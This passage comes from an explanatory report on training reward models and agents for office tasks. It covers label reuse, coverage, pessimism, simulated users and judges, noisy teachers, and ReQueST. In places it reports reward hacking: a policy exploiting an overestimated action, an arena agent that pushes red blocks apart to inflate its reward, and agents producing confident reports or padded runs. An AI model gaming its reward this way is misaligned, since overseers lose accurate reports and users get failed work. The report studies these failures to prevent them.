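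Old labels may also measure something other than what the new training needs. Suppose the support staff marked a run "resolved" if the employee didn't complain within a day. A run that left out two external guests would often count as resolved because the employee never noticed. The "unresolved" marks are probably still useful as signs of failure, but the company would need to recheck the "resolved" ones before using them as signs of success.

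To gauge how useful the old labels are, someone relabels 100 old runs under the new instructions, and 85 of the new labels match the old ones. If 80% of runs are marked successful in both sets, 68% would match by chance, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The company can test the old labels more directly by using its 500 new ones. It trains one reward model on 400 of them and another on the same 400 plus the old labels, then compares the two models on the remaining 100.

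If the old labels help, the company can mix them with the new ones or train on the old ones first and fine-tune on the new ones. In a mixture of 5,000 old labels and 400 new ones, the new ones make up only 7%, so the model will mostly learn the old instructions wherever the two conflict. Counting each new label 12.5 times would give both sets equal weight. Fine-tuning lets the new instructions override the old ones, but with only 400 new labels the model may overfit.

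### What curation achieved in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues repeated the following cycle eight times on the early part of their data:

1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, whether the preference is objective or controversial, and what a good response should contain.
2. People check some of the pairs and decide which response is better. They must use a search engine to check facts, and have a language model run any code.
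3. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and its errors on the human-labelled pairs determine which unchecked pairs to examine next.
4. Several language models label those pairs. Their prompts include similar pairs that people have already labelled, and the method combines their answers.

In step 3, each wrong prediction adds at most eight similar pairs. A correct prediction with probability p adds at most 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is three when p is 0.7 and one when p is 0.95. This is a form of active selection, except that language models do the extra labelling.

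The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the best reward model gave an existing label a probability above 0.5, the label stayed. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The 0.5 threshold can be far lower than SURF's because the reward model only had to confirm a label from another source rather than supply one.

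Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter model averaged 69.1. Tests on an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, suggest that much of the improvement came from curation. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set did not improve the model. Adding curated pairs kept improving the scores, and about 290,000 of them were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

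Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using only the first of the eight cycles. Filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, a gain they say may be due to chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples as they filtered added 0.9 points.

What the human annotators had to work with also mattered.

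| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The descriptions from step 1 as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on a different subset of the data under each condition. Before any annotation, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. For the company, this suggests giving annotators clear guidance and enough time to open the calendar and sent mail, even if that means fewer labels. However, Liu and colleagues note that asking annotators to follow set criteria leaves less room for minority preferences.

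Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the main model's average from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't have the budget to verify the reversed pairs, and they caution that not every discarded pair was mislabelled.

Even this large collection would help only a little in training an office agent. Information-seeking and coding questions make up 73% of it, and planning tasks 0.6%. A reward model could learn from it what a good email looks like, but the pairs compare replies in a conversation, so they contain little evidence about whether an agent took the right action, such as moving the right meeting.

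### When the old data lack the new behaviour

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the kinds of behaviour the trained policy will produce. Poor coverage can ruin training even if every label is correct. Suppose an agent can move a meeting either by editing the existing entry or by deleting it and creating a new one. The old agent always edited, and 80% of its 1,000 labelled runs succeeded. Deleting also releases the meeting room, so the second method would succeed only 30% of the time, but no old run shows this.

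| Way of moving the meeting | Labelled runs | True success rate | Reward model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the entry | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Replace the entry | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The estimate of 0.90 for replacing the entry is a guess. The network outputs a value for every action, and it may rate replacement highly because a newly created entry can look tidy on the final screen. A policy trained to maximise the estimate will always replace the entry, and its success rate will fall from 80% to 30%. Another 10,000 labels on old runs wouldn't help, because those runs only contain editing.

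Theoretical guarantees therefore require the data to contain the best policy's behaviour often enough. For every situation and action, how often the best policy reaches it, divided by how often it appears in the data, must stay below some finite limit. If the best policy takes an action in half of its steps and the data contain it in 1% of theirs, the ratio is 50, and learning needs more data than it would at a ratio of 2. If the action never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite. The data need to cover only a good policy, not every possible one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes this condition as a standard assumption. Without it, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy in the worst case.

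Preference data must also link the alternatives through comparisons, directly or indirectly. Suppose people have compared careful edits with careless edits, and careful replacements with careless replacements, but never an edit with a replacement. Preferences determine only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every replacement changes no prediction about these pairs. The labels therefore can't show which method is better, even though both appear in the data. Comparing some edits with replacements would provide the missing information. So would comparing both with a third method, because the difference between edits and replacements can be calculated from their differences with that method.

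### Why pessimism helps

A pessimistic algorithm lowers its estimate for behaviour that is rare in the data. One common rule subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears. If the penalty is exactly 1/√n, editing gets 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. Replacing never appears, so it gets the lowest possible value, zero, and the policy keeps editing.

The penalty shrinks as the number of labelled runs grows. If 25 labelled replacements had averaged 0.90, their adjusted value would be 0.70, still below editing. With 100 such runs it would be 0.80, and the policy would switch. Pessimism can therefore lead the policy to reject a better method if the data contain too few examples of it. It prevents the collapse to 30% but can't show that replacing works. Finding an improvement that the old agent never tried would require new runs with new labels.

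### Recordings from related tasks

Recordings whose existing labels don't fit a new task may still be useful for learning it. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, 2023) starts with recordings of related tasks in the same environment. The method actively selects pairs from them and collects preferences based on the new task. It learns a range of plausible reward functions from these preferences, then uses offline reinforcement learning to produce a policy.

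An earlier paper on the same approach, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), reports that agents learned tasks that the recordings never explicitly showed. In the office, recordings of moved and cancelled meetings might contain every step needed to cancel one meeting and book another in its place. Reusing the recordings avoids new runs, but people still have to answer every query about the new task. The coverage condition still applies, since new labels can't fill in steps that are missing from the recordings.

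### Good policies from wrong rewards

A policy can perform well after training on old labels even if the labels were bad. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* replaced every reward in many standard offline datasets with zero or another constant, and the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true rewards, or better. Shin likewise concludes that many of these datasets are unsuitable for testing learned rewards, because a trivial reward is enough to train a good policy on them.

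Li and colleagues tested this by training about 16,000 policies. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative, which gives good behaviour the lowest reward. The table shows results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on four sets of recordings from D4RL, a widely used collection of simulated robot data. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. "Imitation" means copying the recorded actions without using rewards.

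| Recordings | Average score in the data | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopping robot, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Two-legged walker, expert policy | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Cheetah-like robot, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

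In the first row, all three wrong rewards led to a better policy than the true reward did. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with how the data were collected. A recording of the hopping robot stops when it falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. A pessimistic algorithm avoids actions that lead outside the data, and a policy can stay within these data for long only by staying upright. The recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average, but the policy trained with zero rewards stayed up for almost all the 1,000 steps allowed.

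That doesn't work for the cheetah-like robot. Its recordings all last 1,000 steps, whether it runs well or badly, so a policy can stay close to the recorded behaviour and still be slow. Replacing the labels with zeros halved the score.

The runs with wrong rewards still depended partly on the true reward, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of each algorithm and kept the one with the best true score. They also removed the final steps in which the hopping robot or the walker fell. In the first row, removing those steps but keeping the true rewards gave a score of 88.1, so the removal alone doesn't explain the result. The result also depends on the algorithm. On recordings of a mediocre walker, an algorithm called CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards but 2.0 when all rewards were set to zero.

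The same cause may explain part of the success that Yu and colleagues had when they tested zero rewards on a hopping robot. Beating imitation also doesn't show that a policy's labels were useful. In the first row, the policy trained with zero rewards scored 94.0 and imitation scored 53.3, although neither had any useful labels.

Recordings from many different policies are more likely to include the best behaviour, but they also give a policy more ways to do badly without leaving the data, so label errors do more damage. Narrow data can be biased in what it contains, and Li and colleagues warn that relabelling can't easily correct this. For example, if the old agent never wrote to external guests, a pessimistic algorithm may keep leaving them out even after people mark those runs as failures.

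### The control run

To find out what the labels contributed, the company can repeat the training with every reward set to zero, keeping the recordings, the algorithm and the number of settings tried the same. Repeating it again with random rewards shows whether the result depends on using zero. If the labels are preferences, the company can instead pick the winner of each pair by coin toss. People then judge new runs from all the policies without knowing how each was trained.

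When runs differ in length, a constant reward of zero is safer than a nonzero one, which would bias comparisons between them. A reward of one per step favours long runs, so an office agent might learn to keep clicking around after finishing its task. A reward of minus one per step favours stopping early.

Suppose the policy trained on the old labels succeeds in 70% of fresh runs, the zero-reward control in 67%, and an imitation policy in 60%. The labels account for only three of the ten points gained over imitation, and those three may be due to chance. With 100 judged runs per policy, the difference between two success rates near 70% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Reducing that to five points takes about 650 judged runs per policy, which exceeds the company's total budget of 500. The company could therefore detect only a large effect, unless a program can check the results.

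Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much a dataset favours good behaviour whatever the rewards:

bias = best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score among the wrong-reward runs)

If 100 is the best possible score, the first row of the table gives 100 / (100 − 91.5) = 11.8, and the last row gives 100 / (100 − 41.0) = 1.7. A high value means a good policy trained on that dataset is weak evidence that its labels are correct. It doesn't show the labels are wrong, and they may still matter on other data. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* found that learned rewards were necessary when the recordings varied widely or covered several tasks. An office agent's logs usually do both, so its labels probably matter more than those in the hopping data. Only a control run on the company's own recordings can confirm this.

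## Using simulators and simulated judges

Old recordings contain only what the old agent did. With a simulator, the company can create the runs it lacks, such as ones in which the agent replaces a calendar entry instead of editing it. It can simulate the environment (a copy of the calendar and mail software), the user who gives the agent instructions and answers its questions, or the person who labels the result. Each simulation introduces its own errors. The simulated environment may show events that wouldn't happen, the simulated user may make requests that employees wouldn't make, and the simulated judge may approve work that employees would reject.

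### Designing comparisons that teach more

In a hand-built simulator, engineers write the rules of the environment. The simulator can produce as many trajectories as computing time allows and return to the same starting point after each one. Mistakes are harmless because an agent that emails the whole company reaches only dummy accounts. The extra trajectories save human effort only if a program can judge them, or if the simulator produces comparisons that yield more information per human answer.

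Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues took the second route in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017). Their method constructs both trajectories itself, searching for the pair whose comparison by the person should most reduce uncertainty about their reward function. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it can do this by gradient-based optimisation, adjusting the trajectories in small steps that make the comparison more informative.

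This search can take a long time for each question. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) therefore generates questions in batches, although the person may then have to answer more of them. The most informative pair can also consist of two unrealistic trajectories, as a driving example in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) shows. That paper recommends showing only trajectories that would be the best choice under some plausible reward function.

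Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, use the same remedy and also redesign the environment. They assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and distance travelled on grass, so the method only has to learn the weights. To produce each question, it goes through four steps:

1. Draw many possible sets of weights from the current belief and keep a few that differ most.
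2. For each set, compute the trajectory that would be best if those weights were right.
3. Calculate the expected information gain for every pair of these trajectories, and keep the best pair.
4. Repeat this in other versions of the environment, and show the person the best pair found in any of them.

The environment matters because different preferences often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the company doesn't know whether employees would rather keep Friday's meeting room or have every guest attend. If the room and all the guests are free on Friday, both preferences lead to the same run, so a comparison can't show which one employees hold. If a guest is busy on Friday in the simulated calendar, the two preferences lead to different runs. If the preferences are equally likely beforehand, and people would choose run A with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, their answer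 provides an average of 0.53 bits of information about which preference they hold.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three domains. The correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match, reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing a route. It passed 0.95 within 4 comparisons in the spacecraft domain and within 10 in the coffee domain. A method modelled on Christiano and colleagues', which shows runs from a policy trained on the current best estimate of the reward, levelled off at about 0.6.

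They also tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 for the method modelled on Christiano and colleagues'. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. These differences were all statistically significant except CRED's lead over random trajectories on the table task. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier to judge.

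Six answers are very few, but the test favoured the method. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, for example that the robot should avoid asphalt, and the true reward depended only on features already on the method's list. The experiment shows that people can efficiently communicate a preference they've been given. If employees cared about something missing from the feature list, such as the tone of an email, CRED couldn't learn it from any number of comparisons.

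Generating new trajectories isn't always necessary. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) tuned a controller in two ways, by choosing pairs from a fixed dataset and by generating new pairs with the controller learned so far. Both did better than random selection.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A policy can learn to rely on anything that is true in its simulator. If simulated invitations arrive instantly but real ones take ten seconds, the agent may treat the delay as a failure and send them again. Engineers can vary such details at random during training, a practice called domain randomisation, but they can vary only the details they think of.

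Good results in a simulator are therefore weak evidence of performance on real tasks. Tung and colleagues ran the learned rewards on physical robots, but their accuracy figures compare reward functions and don't measure how well the robots performed outside the simulation.

The company can check its simulator against a small number of labelled real runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of simulated runs, and people judge 50 real runs of the same tasks and find 38 successes, or 76%. If the true rate were 90%, a result this low would occur about once in 300 tries, so the real rate is almost certainly lower than the simulated one. The size of the gap is less certain, because 50 runs narrow the real rate only to between about 64% and 88%.

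Replaying the real runs' actions in the simulator can show where the gap comes from, and it needs no labels. The first step where the simulated screen differs from the recorded one points to a rule the engineers got wrong. The company should also test any reward model trained on simulated runs against the 50 real labels, because the model may have learned to recognise success from details that appear only in the simulator.

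### Synthetic sessions for language-model agents

An office agent also needs someone to talk to and software that responds, and developers increasingly use language models to simulate both. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the technical reports on Kimi K2 (2025), DeepSeek V3.2 and several other models all put synthetic rather than real-world data at the core of reinforcement learning for agents. It adds that the developers haven't released this data or described in detail how they made it.

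*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, describes a pipeline that starts from only the name of a domain, such as flight booking, and builds a working environment with verified tasks. Another of its pipelines bases its scenarios on O*NET, a US database of occupations. In that pipeline, one language model acts as the agent, a second simulates the user, and a third simulates the tools.

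The model that plays the user runs in a separate session with the roles reversed. Its instructions cast it as the assistant, and it receives the agent's replies as user messages. It never receives the agent's reasoning or tool calls, which a real employee wouldn't see either. This arrangement is probably more stable because chat models have mostly learned to write the assistant's side, which may also explain some of the politeness of simulated users.

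Real online tools are too unstable, and limit requests too tightly, for training at this scale, so a model simulates them. It first checks that the agent supplied every required argument, invented none, and used the right data types. It then writes a realistic output based on the tool's documentation and the session history. These checks catch a call that lacks a required date, but not a simulated calendar that shows a room as free when the real one would show it as booked.

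The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes two simulators. One creates tasks at three levels of difficulty, each with explicit success criteria. In the other, a simulated user reveals its goal gradually. Training on this data alone, without reinforcement learning, gave a score of 60 on Tau²-Bench, a test of agents that use tools. But a language model simulates the user in that benchmark too, so the score doesn't measure how the agent would do with people.

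*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further with DreamGym, in which a language model simulates the whole environment and also assigns the reward. At each step, this model receives the agent's action, the task, the history and several similar past steps. It reasons about what the action would cause, then writes the next state as text. For a shopping site, it lists the products on the page and leaves out the page's code. The reward is 1 if the agent succeeds at the task and 0 otherwise.

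To train this model, Chen and colleagues took recorded trajectories from public benchmarks and had another language model explain why each action led to the next state. The model being trained then learned to produce both the explanation and the state. DreamGym also writes new variations of tasks on which the agent's results are mixed, since uniform results give no training signal.

Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym beat every other method by more than 30% on WebArena, a set of web tasks poorly suited to ordinary reinforcement learning. Where training in the real environment was possible but resource-intensive, agents trained only in DreamGym did about as well as agents trained in the real environment. Agents that started in DreamGym and finished in the real environment performed over 40% better than agents trained from scratch in the real environment, and used less than 10% as much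 real data.

Chen and colleagues argue that training data doesn't have to be perfectly realistic as long as it is varied and actions have sensible consequences. Their results support this for benchmark tasks. The risk is that the same model both simulates the events and judges the outcome, so if it simulates a success that wouldn't really have happened, it will reward the agent for it. The company would need to check some runs in real software.

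### How simulated users differ from people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated users and people were scarce. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) then replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, and a program checks the final state of the database.

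| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 40 in most groups, from four countries | 451, mostly English-speaking people in the US |
| Tasks | 18 retail tasks | 165 airline and retail tasks |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50% (by choice of tasks) | Above 63.6% for most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% |

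In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the average success rates with people and with simulated users differ by only about 5 points, because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded with simulated users. Within levels, the two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. Tasks with 60% success in simulation had 39.0% with people, while tasks that always failed in simulation had 30.8% with people. Some of this last difference may be chance, because each task's level was based on only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time.

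The gap also depends on who the users are. It averaged 11.7 points for US participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

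Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite. For people, the figures were 29.0% and 15.3%. Simulated users also tend to supply names and order numbers at the start, and they rarely complain when the agent makes a mistake. An office agent trained with such users may never learn to ask which meeting an employee means by "the budget thing".

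The people in these studies were also playing customers, following written instructions about an order they had never placed, so they could misread details that a real customer would know. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of the failures in a sample of 45 failed conversations with people to the user, compared with 40.0% in a matching sample with simulated users. Real customers would probably not make some of those mistakes, so the studies may overstate the gap.

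Better instructions for the simulator don't reliably close the gap. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated users to be less polite reduced the gap for the groups they had represented worst. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some features became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, compared with 92.7 between human groups. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the same agent still performs better.

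### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

Most of the label savings reported for robot control come from scripted teachers that never make mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made these programs less perfect by adding one fault at a time:

- Random mistakes: the teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Noisy choice: the teacher picks each clip with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives it, so most of its errors are on close pairs.
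- Skipped questions: the teacher declines to answer if both clips are poor.
- Indifference: the teacher calls two clips equal if their rewards are close.
- Short-sightedness: each step counts for 10% less than the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. A person who judges an office run mainly by its final report makes a similar error.

The thresholds for skipping and indifference rise as the policy improves. If a policy earns 600 points in 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30, and both thresholds are a tenth of that, or 3 points. The teacher skips the question if both clips earn less than 3 points, and calls the clips equal if their scores differ by less than 3.

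Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers often led to poor policies, while skipping a pair or calling its clips equal did little harm. On a four-legged walking task, teachers that did either gave better results than one that always chose. Forcing a choice between nearly equal clips adds little information. But a person still has to watch both clips before skipping them.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for PEBBLE, the method that rescores its stored experience. The walking scores go up to 1,000, and the other two columns show success rates.

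| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering a nail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Indifferent | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips questions | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% random mistakes | 749 | not reported | 93% | not reported |
| 30% random mistakes | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Short-sightedness and a 10% error rate moderately harmed performance on two-legged walking. A 30% error rate ruined performance on every task, even though that teacher gave two to four times as many answers as were budgeted for error rates below 20%. Differences between the first four rows on the hammering task are weak evidence, because results on that task varied enormously from run to run.

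### What this means for claims of label savings

A count of scripted answers is a count of perfect answers, each of which carries more information than a human answer. If people answer wrongly with probability e, their answer to an evenly balanced question carries 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the entropy function used earlier for information gain.

| Share of wrong answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed to match one perfect answer |
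|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

These are ideal figures for purely random mistakes, and a real learning algorithm may need more. The last row is plausible. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. Some of those answers may reflect different ideas of a good backflip rather than mistakes, but a method that needs near-perfect agreement with the experts would fail either way.

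Labelling mistakes can also change which method is best. SURF, the pseudo-labelling method, beat PEBBLE when the teacher made no mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the two at five error rates up to 30%, and SURF's average was lower than PEBBLE's on all six tasks. On two-legged walking, SURF scored 211 and PEBBLE scored 692. Methods that get more out of each label are probably also harmed more by each wrong label.

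RIME, Cheng and colleagues' own method, drops labels that the reward model gives a very low probability, and reverses those with a probability below 0.001. It averaged 838 on two-legged walking. With 100 answers from the students, it trained the robot to do repeated backflips. But it still needed more labels as errors increased. At a 30% error rate, doubling the number of answers raised its walking score from 493 to 741.

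Random mistakes are also the easiest kind to handle, because they partly cancel out. If employees overlook a missing guest whenever the invitation list is long, their labels on those runs are all wrong in the same direction, and more labels reinforce the error. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for testing methods with mistakes that depend on what the clips contain, and notes that most earlier work assumed a perfect teacher.

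If a method has been shown to need fewer labels only with a perfect scripted teacher, that is evidence that the algorithm can work with few labels, but not an estimate of how many a person would have to give. Before relying on the result, the company could rerun the method with 10% and 30% of the scripted answers reversed. If the method still needs fewer labels, a trial with a few dozen human answers would show what error rate to expect.

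### Language models as simulated annotators

No scoring rule exists for most written work, so a scripted teacher can't judge it. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) instead prompted language models to give preferences in place of crowdworkers, which let researchers compare training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. Many of the experiments described earlier, including Ye and Benton's, use a language model in this role.

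Later evidence suggests that the reliability of such a judge depends on the question. Zhou and colleagues had people rate conversations they had just taken part in, then had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and overall quality by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. In *OSReward*, by contrast, automatic judges mostly accepted too many failed runs, so a developer can't correct for a judge's bias without measuring it on the task at hand.

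A program that checks the simulator's final state can also misjudge a run. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had failed, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those it had passed. The program accepts only one final state, so it fails an agent whose valid solution ends in a different one. Other auditors have found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks, and some participants may have missed real errors. If the company's program passes a run only when Thursday's original entry shows Friday, it will fail an agent that properly cancelled the meeting and created a new one for Friday.

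## Generating trajectories and getting them labelled

A world model learns from recordings the rules that engineers would have to write by hand for a simulator. The company could train one on its 10,000 office runs and use it to generate runs that never happened, such as one in which the agent deletes the whole calendar. DreamGym also generates events with a model, but the same model decides the reward. ReQueST, DROPJ and RENEW, described below, have people judge the trajectories. D-REX and West-of-N rank two trajectories without asking anyone, based on how a program produced or picked them.

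### Asking people about hypothetical behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts from a few imperfect demonstrations with labels, then works as follows:

1. A policy that acts at random collects trajectories without any human involvement, and a world model trains on them.
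2. The method constructs four new trajectories in the world model. One maximises the disagreement between several reward models, one maximises the predicted reward, one minimises it, and one is as different as possible from everything already labelled.
3. A person marks each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The reward models train again on all the labels, and the method returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied.

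The agent then acts by model predictive control. It tries out sequences of actions in the world model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the start of it in the real environment, and plans again.

The other three kinds of trajectory have different uses from those selected for disagreement. The trajectory with the highest predicted reward shows what an agent trained on the current reward model would try to do. For the office agent, this might be a run containing only a confident final report. A person can mark it as neutral before any agent learns to produce such runs. The trajectory with the lowest predicted reward shows harmful behaviour, which real recordings seldom contain. Novel trajectories help early on, when the reward models may all agree on a wrong prediction.

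Searching for informative trajectories can produce unrealistic ones, as it did in hand-built simulators, so ReQueST adds a second term:

query = the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J is one of the four objectives, and p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives to the trajectory. Suppose run A has an informativeness of 0.9 and a log probability of −20, and run B has 0.6 and −5. With λ at zero, the method shows the person run A. At any λ above 0.02, it shows run B, because A's extra 0.3 in informativeness no longer makes up for its lower probability.

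The best λ differed between tasks. In a test on handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best. In Car Racing, a video game in which a car follows a winding track seen from above, the strictest setting worked best, where every step had to follow the world model's predictions. Reddy and colleagues found that looser settings produced clips of the car that nobody could interpret. They also had to start each trajectory from a real recorded frame.

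The most striking result comes from a navigation task in which an agent must cross a square map to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The agent starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training, but in the upper right corner, close to it, during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that used labels only for trajectories the agent had actually produced in training, either by maximising the current reward model or by moving at random. ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, whereas the baselines' reward models detected none of them and their agents failed 75% of the time.

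This is a proof of principle in a task built to favour the method. The users were simulated and labelled every state correctly. The rule for how the agent moves was written by hand rather than learned, and λ was zero. Each query was one jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, so the method in effect asked about single points. A simpler approach that asked about randomly chosen points also learned, though more slowly, so most of the gain over the baselines seems to come from asking about places the agent had never reached. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse.

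Car Racing was a harder test, because ReQueST had to learn the world model from images and the tracks didn't differ systematically between training and test. ReQueST still beat both baselines, which rarely drove off the road and so gathered few examples of unsafe driving. Leaving out the trajectories with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most in Car Racing, while leaving out the uncertain ones hurt it on the digits and the map. The user was again simulated.

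### Human contractors in a 3D arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated ReQueST with people supplying all the data. The agent sees through a first-person camera and has to eat three apples in an arena. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

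Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to avoid the edge. A world model was then trained on their 15,000 trajectories. One contractor drew reward sketches, the curves described earlier for labelling robot videos, on 500 clips that the world model generated from random actions. After a reward model was trained on these sketches, the same contractor sketched 200 more clips, half optimised for high predicted reward and half for low.

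| Human work | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena, to train the world model | 20 | 160 hours |
| Sketching rewards for 500 random clips | 1 | 8 hours |
| Sketching rewards for 200 optimised clips | 1 | 2 hours |

Labelling took only 6% of the total, so the method mainly replaced one kind of human work with another. That is worthwhile if one world model can serve many tasks. With ten tasks at 10 hours of sketching each, the average would fall from 170 hours per task to 26. Rahtz and colleagues didn't test this, and they trained a separate world model for each of their six versions of the arena. An office agent's logs already exist, which would remove much of the work of exploring, but an agent doing its job covers less than people who set out to explore.

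The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half of its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than the standard agent's, counting the contractors' falls. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before, so training the world model didn't require recordings of falls.

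A second version of the arena tested whether an agent would tamper with its own reward. The distance between two red blocks set the standard agent's training reward, and the agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of eating apples. ReQueST's agent took its reward from the sketches, which were negative near the blocks, and was the only agent that could do the task.

The form of the label mattered a lot. When contractors marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral instead of drawing curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. The sketched curves rose as the agent got closer to an apple, so the reward model could learn from many more clips. Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches.

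An agent that maximised only the sketched reward would walk up to an apple and stand beside it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus of 100 for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple. The baselines had the true rewards but didn't receive this bonus.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method relies on near-misses. People could show where the arena's edge was without falling off it, but when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, there is almost no near-miss to show between a safe cup and a broken one. Much office work has the same problem. An email to the whole company is harmless until someone clicks "Send", and the screen just before that click looks like any other draft. The company would need recordings of such mistakes from a test system, where they do no harm.

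Developers could in principle also use a world model to check whether an agent is safe before deploying it. Rahtz and colleagues' models didn't stay coherent over a whole episode, so they weren't accurate enough for this.

### A person plays inside the world model

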